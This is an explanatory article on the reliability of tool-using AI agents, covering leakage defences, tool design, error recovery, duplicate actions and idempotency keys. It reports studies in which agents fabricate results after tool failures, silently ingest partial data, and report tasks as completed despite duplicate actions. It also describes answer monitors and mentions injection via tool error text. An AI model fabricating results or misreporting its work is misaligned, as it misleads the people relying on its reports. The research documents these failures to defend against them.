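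*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that combines privacy instructions with a component that intercepts every tool call and a check for sensitive records, even paraphrased ones, going to unknown recipients. Under attack, 0.5% of runs leaked data. When the researchers removed most of the instructions, the rate rose to 8.8%, while performance on harmless tasks barely changed (72.4% before, 74.4% after). The enforced checks apparently prevented much of the leakage, but they weren't sufficient alone.

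Such rules take effort to write and maintain, because somebody has to decide which data may go where and for what purpose. They can also miss sensitive conclusions that the model infers from harmless data. The lunch, the contact card and the search may each be labelled harmless, so a rule that checks only labels would not block what the model infers from them together. A harness could treat everything the model writes after reading private data as private, but then a refund agent could hardly write to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists human approval for high-risk conclusions among the remaining options and describes none of them as settled.

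### Fewer steps and fewer tools

The arithmetic supports Gaikwad's preference for task-level tools, which do a whole job in one call. Merging 20 steps into 5 raises the chance of success from 36% to 77% if each merged call is still 95% reliable. That is plausible when the errors come from the model's choices, but less so when they come from the services behind the tool. Task-level tools are less flexible, though. A combined refund tool may be useless if the customer wants half the money back and a voucher for the rest, and a developer who adds a tool for every such case ends up with another long list of tools.

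Typed results, which have named fields such as `amount_cents`, make it less likely that the model misreads a value or copies the wrong one. A program can also check them before the next call. This check covers only form, so a valid payment number that belongs to another customer passes. Neither Mak nor Patel tested typed results separately, so the case for them rests mainly on ordinary programming experience.

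Another approach is to keep all the tools but show the model only a few at a time. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* recommends that harnesses reveal tools progressively. But in controlled tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55.3% to 13.5% when it saw only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the task. Letting the model search for tools as it worked brought the rate back up to 36.9%. The likely reason is that a task about sending a message doesn't mention network accelerators, so a search for similar wording won't find that tool even if the task needs it.

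Patel and colleagues tested a version in which the model had to find tool definitions in files. Accuracy fell by an average of 32 percentage points when the number of definitions grew to 128, and all 14 models got worse. Hiding a tool that the chain needs can therefore do more damage than showing a hundred unneeded ones, although both tests used particular search methods and a better one might do well.

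### Letting the model write the program

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* argues for having models write programs that call tools. Suppose an agent has to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from a document store into a sales database. With ordinary calls, the model reads the transcript and then writes it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens and may introduce mistakes. A program can move the text without showing it to the model. It can also filter a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows down to the five relevant ones. In one example, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 because the model loads only the tool definitions it needs, but Anthropic describes no experiment behind the figure.

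Privacy also benefits, because the harness can replace names and addresses with placeholders before the model sees them. It restores the real values when the data goes to the next tool, so the model never sees a real address that it could paste into an email.

Mak and colleagues tested the general claim by comparing agents that called typed tools one by one, agents that wrote programs that called the same tools, and agents that had only a shell. They used tasks from the software company and another 480 from banking, consulting and law. The scores include partial credit.

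| Tasks and model | Single calls | Program over the same tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 44.9%, 945,000 tokens | 52.9%, 406,000 | 69.4%, 264,000 |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 45.3%, 465,000 | 45.1%, 242,000 | 67.1%, 377,000 |
| Professional work, Opus 4.8 | 41.1%, 397,000 | 40.1%, 337,000 | 48.5%, 215,000 |
| Professional work, GPT-5.5 | 39.8%, 328,000 | 37.8%, 256,000 | 44.6%, 176,000 |

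Programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens but improved the score in only one of the four comparisons. The reductions are smaller than in Anthropic's example but still worthwhile.

Patel and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion, but their data only partly support it. Eleven of their 14 models did at least as well with programs as with single calls. The average still fell from 78.6% to 77.0%, because the three models with the line-break problem lost 20 to 27 points. The test tools also only returned their own arguments. In a task that used a circle's circumference as the side of a square, the program calculated the circumference itself and didn't need the first tool's answer. The study therefore measures whether models can write the calls, but provides little evidence about chains where nobody knows the next value in advance.

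The shell led in the table even though Mak and colleagues had written 60 tools specifically for the software company. Giving shell agents those tools as well brought no detectable improvement. Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*, had reached a similar view from practice and preferred command-line programs to MCP tools for his programming agents. But a shell can run whatever its account permits, so in the shop it would be a broader version of `run_sql`. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell only where the owner can isolate the agent. Where security rules forbid one, they recommend programs that can call only an approved list of tools.

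Either way, the owner has to run code that nobody has reviewed, which Anthropic says requires an isolated environment, resource limits, and monitoring. Programs can also fail more often than single calls. On the software company tasks, only 65.2% of the program agents' calls succeeded, compared with 93.3% of single calls, possibly because a program has to anticipate errors that a model could otherwise handle as they arise. If a program sends the refund and crashes while recording it, a model that runs it again may pay the customer twice. And a model that sees only the printed result can't notice that the order record already shows a refund for the lamp.

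### Where the path is known

Some chains don't need a model to choose the steps. At the shop, a model could read the customer's letter and decide that it asks for a refund on broken goods. A script could then find the order, check for an earlier refund, send the money, record the refund and write to the customer. The script would check for an earlier refund every time, because a developer wrote that step into it.

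This leaves the model with one decision, but the script is as inflexible as any other. Neither Mak nor Patel included a fixed workflow in the comparison, so their results don't show how much reliability it adds. A developer can get a rough idea from the shop's own traces. If nine in ten refunds follow the same four calls, a script can handle those and the agent can handle the rest.

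## What do agents do when a tool call fails?

The refund agent's second call to `record_refund` made sense only if the order service might soon recover. If the agent's account had lost its permission to record refunds, repeating the call would not have helped.

### Four kinds of error

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors into four kinds according to what the agent should do next.

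| Kind | Example from the shop | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The order service is restarting | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The amount must be in cents | Call again with 6000 instead of 60 |
| Unrecoverable | The agent's account may not record refunds | Stop and tell a person |
| Ambiguous | No order exists under this address | Investigate |

An agent should repeat a call only if running it twice does no harm. A timeout from `refund_payment` doesn't show whether the customer has already received the money, so a retry could refund them twice. An error is "unrecoverable" if the agent can't fix it, even though someone with the right access might fix it quickly. An ambiguous error has no single right response. For example, if a file is missing, the agent may have the wrong path or the file may never have existed, so the agent should list the folder first.

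The wording of an error doesn't always show whether the problem is temporary or permanent. Woo and colleagues left the phrase "not available" out of their rules for sorting error messages automatically, because programs use it for both.

### Giving up too soon and trying for too long

Woo and colleagues tested how six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters responded when a tool call failed with a transient error. Five of the six retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never retried. The same five corrected fixable errors in 2 to 80% of cases, depending on the model, even though the error message showed what to change.

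Larger models also fail tasks because of errors that a retry would fix. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which selected tools fail in controlled ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked. When a tool returned an error on the first call but would have worked on the second, the model completed 49%. A prompt that warned of failures and outlined how to recover raised this to 75.5%, so the model could evidently recover but often didn't without the prompt.

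The opposite mistake is to keep trying when nothing will change. In a small test by Woo and colleagues, a programming agent needed data from a service that refused it access. The agent sent the service an average of 7.7 requests per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, had agents solve science problems with 1,780 specialised tools and analysed 6,617 errors. In one run, an agent asked a chemistry tool for a molecule's three-dimensional properties, got an error about a missing parameter, and called the tool again with the parameter filled in. Such recoveries were uncommon, and the median model adapted in any way to only 32.9% of errors. It refined its arguments in 6.6% of cases and successfully switched to another approach in 15.3%. Its "loop escape" rate was 35.7%, where 100% would mean it never repeated an identical call.

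Across all models, the number of tool calls was only weakly related to success. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some have as few as 4 billion parameters, so current agents probably do better.

Shen and colleagues also measured how often a model's next action after an error was correct. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate was 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. They interpret this as a difficult phase that strong models get through, but such large swings could also result from having few errors at each stage. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

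Exact repetition was much rarer in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks. Depending on the type of fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2% of runs, but with identical arguments in only 0.8 to 1.8%. A timeout in this test happened only once, so repeating the call worked and the agent had no reason to loop. In SciAgentGym, by contrast, a call with a missing parameter fails every time. Very small models seem especially prone to exact repetition. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that a record of the failure in the prompt raised the probability of repeating the failed call from 0.06 to 0.54 in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

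### Honest failure and fabrication

An agent that can't complete a task can report the failure accurately, or it can fabricate, stating as fact a specific result it never obtained. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how often each happens. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases and a local web server, so an agent that tries to open a protected file gets a real error from the operating system.

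The environment contains eight tools and 30 tasks. Each task requires a minimum of between two and seven calls and has an alternative route to the answer. The researchers introduced one of nine faults per run. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases had a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, and the other six faults never cleared. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault, each with a limit of 20 steps.

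The researchers compared every final answer with the true one. They counted a wrong or unsupported value as fabrication. If the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, they counted that as honest failure.

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
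| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750, because it had received only half of the table's rows and added those up. Someone reading the report would have no reason to doubt the total.

The two Llama models date from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. DeepSeek-V4, the only model of the 2026 generation, fabricated least. More capable models may therefore fabricate less, but the link isn't simple, because Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often.

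Kaynar and colleagues had good reason to grade answers instead of behaviour. When two language models sorted 216 runs into categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication, they chose the same category for only 67% of runs. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58. The same models agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91, when they judged the three outcomes in the table. Agreement was also low in Kraishan's study when a person and a model coded whether an agent had missed a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away. Their kappa was 0.47, and it rose to 0.69 when they coded only whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Percentages for correct answers are therefore more reliable than percentages for drift or rationalisation, at least when a language model did the labelling.

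### Silent ingestion

Fabrication also depended on the type of fault.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
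| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for how agents handle partial data. The agent accepts a damaged result as valid when it first arrives, because half a table looks like a complete one. It then builds its answer on that result without repeating the call or mentioning a problem. When an agent is denied permission to open a file, it has nothing to build on, so it usually reports the failure.

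A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. It kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, in 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when they got a denial. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% with a denial, while the rates for Llama-3.1-8B were much closer, at 37% and 33%.

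The 38.3% in the table is probably too low for results that really were incomplete. In 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault fired, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Fault type explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, so neither predicts a particular run well.

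When a fault never cleared, agents that retried more fabricated less often. Those that retried the failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs, while those that retried three or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

Retries mostly indicate that the agent has seen an error, so this doesn't show that retrying makes an agent more honest. The retry count covers only calls that visibly failed, which excludes calls that returned partial data. Runs with partial data therefore fall into the low-retry group unless another call also failed, and they raise that group's fabrication rate. Among runs where the system denied access, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% however often the agent retried.

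### Can an agent notice a wrong result?

Kraishan tested whether agents notice a failure separately from whether they recover from it. In some runs the tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an error and 58.8% of the runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked, so the 58.8% includes some false alarms.

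ToolMaze classifies tool failures by whether the tool returns an error or a wrong result, and by whether the fault clears or persists. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models from 2026, whose prompts all included a warning about failures. An agent counts as having recovered if it repeated the call, took another route, or stopped when no route existed.

| What the tool returned | Cleared on the next call | Lasted |
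|---|---|---|
| An error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Newer models therefore still have this problem. Model size also helps less with recovery than with ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that, among six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on ordinary tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery.

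Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results. Kraishan instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the result of every call, but it caught no more wrong values than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data. This cut fabrication after denied permission from 15% to 6% but didn't reduce it with partial data (38% before, 40% after), because an agent that mistakes a partial table for the whole one doesn't recognize that it is inventing data.

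The ToolMaze warning did help with wrong results, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.8% to 43.3% when the wrong result came only once. The warning was more specific than the other two instructions, since it told the agent that tools might fail and what to do about it. But Zhu and colleagues used it only in runs that contained a fault, so they didn't measure whether it also makes agents waste time on good data.

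Evidence on whether more reasoning helps is also mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, correct answers stayed at about 46% but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often (counting only faults the agent wrote about), changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. Kaynar tested the same model with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training. Together, the studies suggest that some written reasoning is useful, but not that the more expensive reasoning model is safer.

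### Checking results and answers

If the agent doesn't notice a bad result, other software can check it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) collects rules from runs without faults, for example that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the harness passes it to the agent with a note that describes the violation and lists other tools that might provide the information. The agent can ignore the note.

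On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with plausible but wrong results, these notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Without the list of tools, a warning was no better than no note, and more detail about what was wrong made no detectable difference. The rules caught 79.6% of the faults and flagged only 1.4% of good results, but a rule that prices must be positive can't catch a wrong price that is positive. For faults modelled on real incidents that the rules didn't cover, detection fell to 46% and completion didn't improve.

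Kaynar and colleagues check mainly the final answer. Their monitor uses a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, this model reviews every step and can send the agent a correction, up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor checks it in up to four ways:

- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
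- If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the value from the rows that the agent retrieved.
- Sonnet checks only whether the answer addresses the original question.

An agent whose answer is rejected can revise and resubmit it once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin the run. The monitor relies on code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

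The monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The two Llama models improved the most. Claude Haiku fabricated less often, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. Without the last check, fabrication was 13.4%.

With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It didn't act in 224 of these 324 runs because no error had appeared. The recalculation doesn't help either, because if the agent received half the rows and added them up correctly, the code gets the same wrong total.

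The monitor also adds many model calls, averaging 6.4 per run compared with the agent's 11 steps. Some of the improvement may come from Sonnet's advice rather than the checks, and the study has no comparison with giving Sonnet the task directly.

### The same error in a different place

An agent's prompt labels each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool, and an error normally arrives in a tool message. Woo and colleagues tested whether moving the error information out of the tool message changes what the agent does. Their three studies cover 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

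The first study used 60 invented scenarios with six tools that only read data. The researchers either left the error in the tool message or removed the failed call and described it in a note attached to the user's message. They ran both versions with and without a sentence of guidance, such as "The failure was temporary, and the same call should now succeed."

Moving the error into the user's message and adding guidance each improved the next action after transient and fixable errors in five of six models. When the guidance was identical, putting the note in the user's message still worked better for four models, and the other two showed no significant difference. The guidance reveals the right action, so the study measures whether models follow advice in different places, not whether they can diagnose an error.

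The note had a serious side effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which kept calling tools after unrecoverable errors. It didn't stop in any of 60 cases, even when instructed "Do not call any tool again." When the note appeared in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

The second study therefore left the failed call and its error in the conversation and added the note in a new message, labeled as the user's but written by the software. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note was added after it. Across all models, adding the note beat replacing the call by 3.9 points in the smaller group and 5.3 in the larger, but nearly all of the gain came from the two Llama models.

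The researchers also inserted errors into recorded sessions of a real programming agent. The new arrangement raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% with one model and about 23% to 58% with another. This test covered only 30 points of failure, all from six sessions.

The third study built the arrangement into an inference engine, the program that runs a model and assembles its prompt. The engine had to recognise and classify the errors itself. On ToolMaze, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Qwen3-8B's success rate on transient errors rose from 3% to 43%. For permanent faults, a model only had to stop calling the tool to pass this version of the test.

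On Kraishan's 24 tasks, the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points, which is no measurable gain, possibly because there was little room for improvement. Two fault-free runs by the same model reached the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a timeout or a renamed argument matched a fault-free run about 59% of the time, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced the rate, to 39.9%, and the engine treated that error as ambiguous and gave no guidance.

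The engine added the right guidance to only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, no guidance to 66.3%, and the wrong guidance to the rest. A comparison program that was given the exact type of each injected error did better than the engine by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool message, the weaker position. So identifying the error correctly may well matter more than where the guidance is placed.

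The programming agent whose data service refused access also behaved better with the engine's notes. It made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the notes, it reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B, and in the rest it wrote a file of invented data. The test had only six tasks. After transient errors, the notes helped Qwen3-32B but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse.

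Developers who copy this arrangement should consider who writes the error text. Models tend to give user messages more authority than tool messages, so an attacker who controls a tool could put instructions in an error and have the harness repeat them in a user message. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it.

### Retry handlers in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness. Woo and colleagues list the error handling in four common products:

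- Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance to reflect on the error.
- LangChain has one component for tool errors and another for retries.
- OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a crash inside a tool into a message for the model, which developers can customise.
- Claude Code lets developers add text to the prompt after a failed call.

Woo and colleagues surveyed these handlers in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them. The closest evidence is their own comparison of the engine with a program that automatically retried failed tools. The program did about as well as the engine on Kraishan's tasks, but the engine had no effect on those tasks.

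In RetryRealistic, a transient fault cleared on half of all retries, so three automatic retries would clear it with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, before the error reached the model. Of the runs with these faults, 25 to 39% ended in honest failure. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but in others the agent probably stopped too soon. When a permission is denied, three retries just add delay. A handler should therefore retry only errors that it can identify as transient, on calls that are safe to repeat.

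The connection to the model can fail too. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, a testing tool by Tan and colleagues that introduces faults there by altering the model provider's responses. Woo and colleagues cite drops of up to 50 points in the share of tasks that agents solved on the first attempt. If the model's response never arrives, the harness has to retry because it has no model output to act on.

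### Writing an error message

An error message for an agent should state which of the four kinds it belongs to. The tool's developer often knows the kind and can put it in a field, such as the retry fields that Cloudflare now returns. Otherwise, the model or the harness has to infer the kind from the message's wording, which Woo and colleagues' engine managed less than a third of the time on ToolMaze.

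The message should also list what the agent can do next. Panthi and Abdelfattah found such a list more useful than a fuller diagnosis. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Ray and Goyal in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks. More information isn't always necessary, though. In another study Woo and colleagues cite, agents that wrote database queries did about as well with the database's raw errors as with explanations based on its structure.

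In the shop, `record_refund` returned only "order service unavailable". A more helpful message would be "Temporary failure. Refund `rf_31` has not been recorded. Repeat this call in 30 seconds. If it fails again, call `notify_staff`." The shop would also have to give the agent a `notify_staff` tool and a way to wait. The developer should choose the alternative tools in the message by hand or check them. If software automatically listed every tool that can update an order, the message would include `run_sql`, the workaround the shop wants to prevent.

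Partial data needs a different remedy because there is no error message to rewrite. Kraishan recommends checking values as they enter the agent's prompt. A tool that returns rows can make this easier by including the total, as in "rows 1 to 50 of 100". The harness can then fetch the rest or flag the result as incomplete before the agent adds anything up. This works only if the tool can detect that rows are missing. If the database itself has lost half the orders, the total will be wrong too.

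## How can actions be repeated or undone safely?

In the refund example, the payment provider replied at once that it had accepted refund `rf_31`. Suppose instead that it sends the 60 euros but its reply doesn't arrive before the harness stops waiting. The model receives "Error: timeout" and calls `refund_payment` again, and the customer gets back 120 euros for a 60-euro lamp.

### What a timeout leaves open

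A timeout shows only that no answer came in time. The request may have been lost before anything happened, the provider may have paid and only the reply was lost, or the request may still be in a queue and go through in a minute. The model gets the same text in all three cases. A developer of agents at Amazon Advertising writes in Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026) that calls that run twice have taken up more time than any other kind of failure, including wrong answers from the model.

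*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how current agents handle this, using nine models and six simulated services, such as billing and email, over 25,930 runs. A hidden ledger recorded every effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. The six strongest models' rate was 56% when the request was still on its way and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the last case, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

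These figures may make the agents look more reliable than they would otherwise be, since each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could have resolved. The final reports were also a poor way to detect duplicates, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

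### Checking before repeating

The refund agent could look up the refunds already made on `pay_88` before it pays again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds this check into a wrapper around the tools. After an error that leaves the outcome unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and runs a read-only check that a developer wrote for the task. If the action has taken effect, the wrapper returns a success to the model. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again. It repeats the call only if the check finds that the action didn't happen, and at most once.

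The check has to cover the whole result. If the service crashed halfway, an invoice row may exist with the wrong amount, and checking only that the row exists would miss the error.

Mansoor and colleagues ran 300 simulated episodes with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. But the formal test for that task checked only the customer's status, so a run could pass even if the customer got two welcome messages.

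The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the prompt told the other agents to retry without checking. Li put a similar wrapper around four current models and found almost no benefit, apparently because good models already do most of what the wrapper does. In runs with a fault, Claude Opus 5.5 performed the action exactly once 77% of the time both with and without the wrapper, and the weakest of the four models rose from 59% to 62%.

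In a smaller comparison, Mansoor and colleagues tested a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for blind retries, and it completed slightly more tasks than the full wrapper. The test covered one task at one fault level, so the two versions may be equally good, but the results provide no evidence that retrying helped much.

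#### When the check misleads

Many services keep several copies of their data, and some copies lag behind. If an agent checks a lagging copy for a refund it has already issued (a stale read), it finds none and pays again. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their wrapper can't prevent this. Li tested agents that checked the data after a lost reply, then either resent the request or moved on. They caused duplicates in 0.8% of runs when the data was current and 13.4% when it could lag.

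Li proves that even a check against current data can't rule out a duplicate while the first request may still be on its way. If an agent always finishes the job when its first request is lost, it must resend the request at some point. If the first request is merely delayed until after that point, every earlier check returns the same result as if it had been lost. The agent therefore resends it, and both requests go through.

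Checking whether a request went through is reliable only if the agent knows how long the request can stay in the queue and waits that long before checking. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes raised exactly-once success from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking achieved only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

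Agents duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to check, compared with 28 to 31% of those they could look up but couldn't label with a key. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person. A harness can discourage them from asking. One version sent the model a message that the harness would verify any repeated request, and GPT-6 Sol then asked for help less often. Its duplicates of slow requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

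### Idempotency keys

Another remedy is to make the second call harmless. An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent. Sending 60 euros is not, but an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognize a repeated request, can make it so.

When the payment provider receives a new key, it makes the refund and stores the result under that key. If the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without making another refund. Two copies of a request may arrive at almost the same moment, so the provider has to claim the key in a single database operation before it makes the refund. According to Foojay, the second request then waits for the first one's result.

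Li compared services that mostly didn't accept keys with versions that accepted a key on every write that needed one. The table shows the share of runs with duplicates for four models, three of which are among the six strongest.

| What happened | Few services accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Service acted, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Service acted but returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
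| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Agents used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault. When agents retried a slow request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

Some models choose keys unreliably. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an irrelevant one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models from the same family chose correctly every time.

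A key also does nothing if the service ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to every write in 12 workflows, but only three of the services supported them. Under a simple rule that repeated failed calls, duplicates fell from 53% of trials to 45%. On a subscription renewal whose service supported keys, safe recovery rose from 40% to 100%. The agents used two small Llama models, but a better model couldn't have made the other services support keys.

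Keys also expire. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores results for 24 hours by default. If the shop's agent stops on Friday and repeats the call on Monday, a service with that default would treat the old key as new and pay again.

### What changes when a model writes the request

A model that repeats a request writes it again from scratch, whereas an ordinary program usually resends the same data. The refund agent might give the reason as "lamp arrived broken" the first time and "customer reports broken lamp" the second. If software computes the key from the full content of the request, the new wording produces a new key and the provider makes a second refund.

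Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the content and a time window. This is safe if the wrapper repeats the stored call, but it may fail if the model writes a new one.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. After a transfer, the harness restored the agent to just before it. In all 10 trials, the agent then made up a new reference number and the bank paid again. In 10 trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice. The experiment used one model in one harness, but the cause is general. Even at a model's most predictable setting, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change what it writes.

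So the harness should create the key when the agent first decides to act, store it, and attach it to every later attempt. Li recommends that the harness also override any key the model supplies. Recognising that two calls are attempts at the same action is harder. *Agent-First Tool API* computes the key from selected fields, which could be the order number and the amount but not the free-text reason. That works for a refund on one lamp, but if the customer bought two lamps at 60 euros each and both arrived broken, the service would block the second, legitimate refund.

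Foojay adds an identifier that the system assigns when it plans a step and keeps through all retries, while a new step gets a new identifier. Foojay's key still includes a hash of the arguments, a short code computed from their content, so the harness must either resend the original arguments or leave free text out of the hash. In the shop, the harness could build the key from the complaint number, the item and the action, such as "complaint 902, lamp 1, refund".

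If the model changes the amount on the second attempt but sends the same key, services that follow the payment company Stripe's rules reject the request because the key belongs to the original one. The agent gets an error, and the customer doesn't get a second payment. But a key protects only the service that receives it. If the agent reacts to a timeout by sending a voucher of the same value through another tool, that request doesn't go through the payment provider, so the key can't block it.

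### Waiting times and multiplied retries

Even a safe retry shouldn't happen immediately. To avoid retry storms on overloaded services, engineers increase the wait after each failure and add a random amount so that callers don't all retry at once. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) waits half a second at first and increases the wait to about 32 seconds. It never retries a request that failed because of a login error or malformed content. If a service specifies a wait of more than about a minute, the harness treats that as a usage limit and doesn't retry.

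Agents often have several layers that retry, and their attempts multiply. Suppose the shop's network library makes three attempts before it reports a failure to the harness, the harness also makes three attempts, and the model calls the tool three times. The provider then receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests for one refund. If the requests carry no key and the provider pays each time but every reply gets lost, the broken lamp costs the shop 1,620 euros. With a key, the shop pays only 60 euros, but an overloaded provider still has to answer 27 requests.

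Real systems do retry at several layers. The system behind *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web research, has separate retry limits for requests to the model, malformed responses, crashed processes and resuming from saved progress. When a call to a web tool fails, the system passes the error to the model instead of automatically repeating the call. Repeating a request to the model is comparatively harmless because it only produces text. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in healthcare administration, used OpenAI's Agents SDK to retry model requests up to 10 times, with randomised waits that grew longer between attempts.

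Hidden retries of writes are much worse. Li let a library silently repeat failed calls up to three times, as many libraries do by default. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50% because, whenever a reply was lost, the library repeated the write and created a duplicate before the model could check anything.

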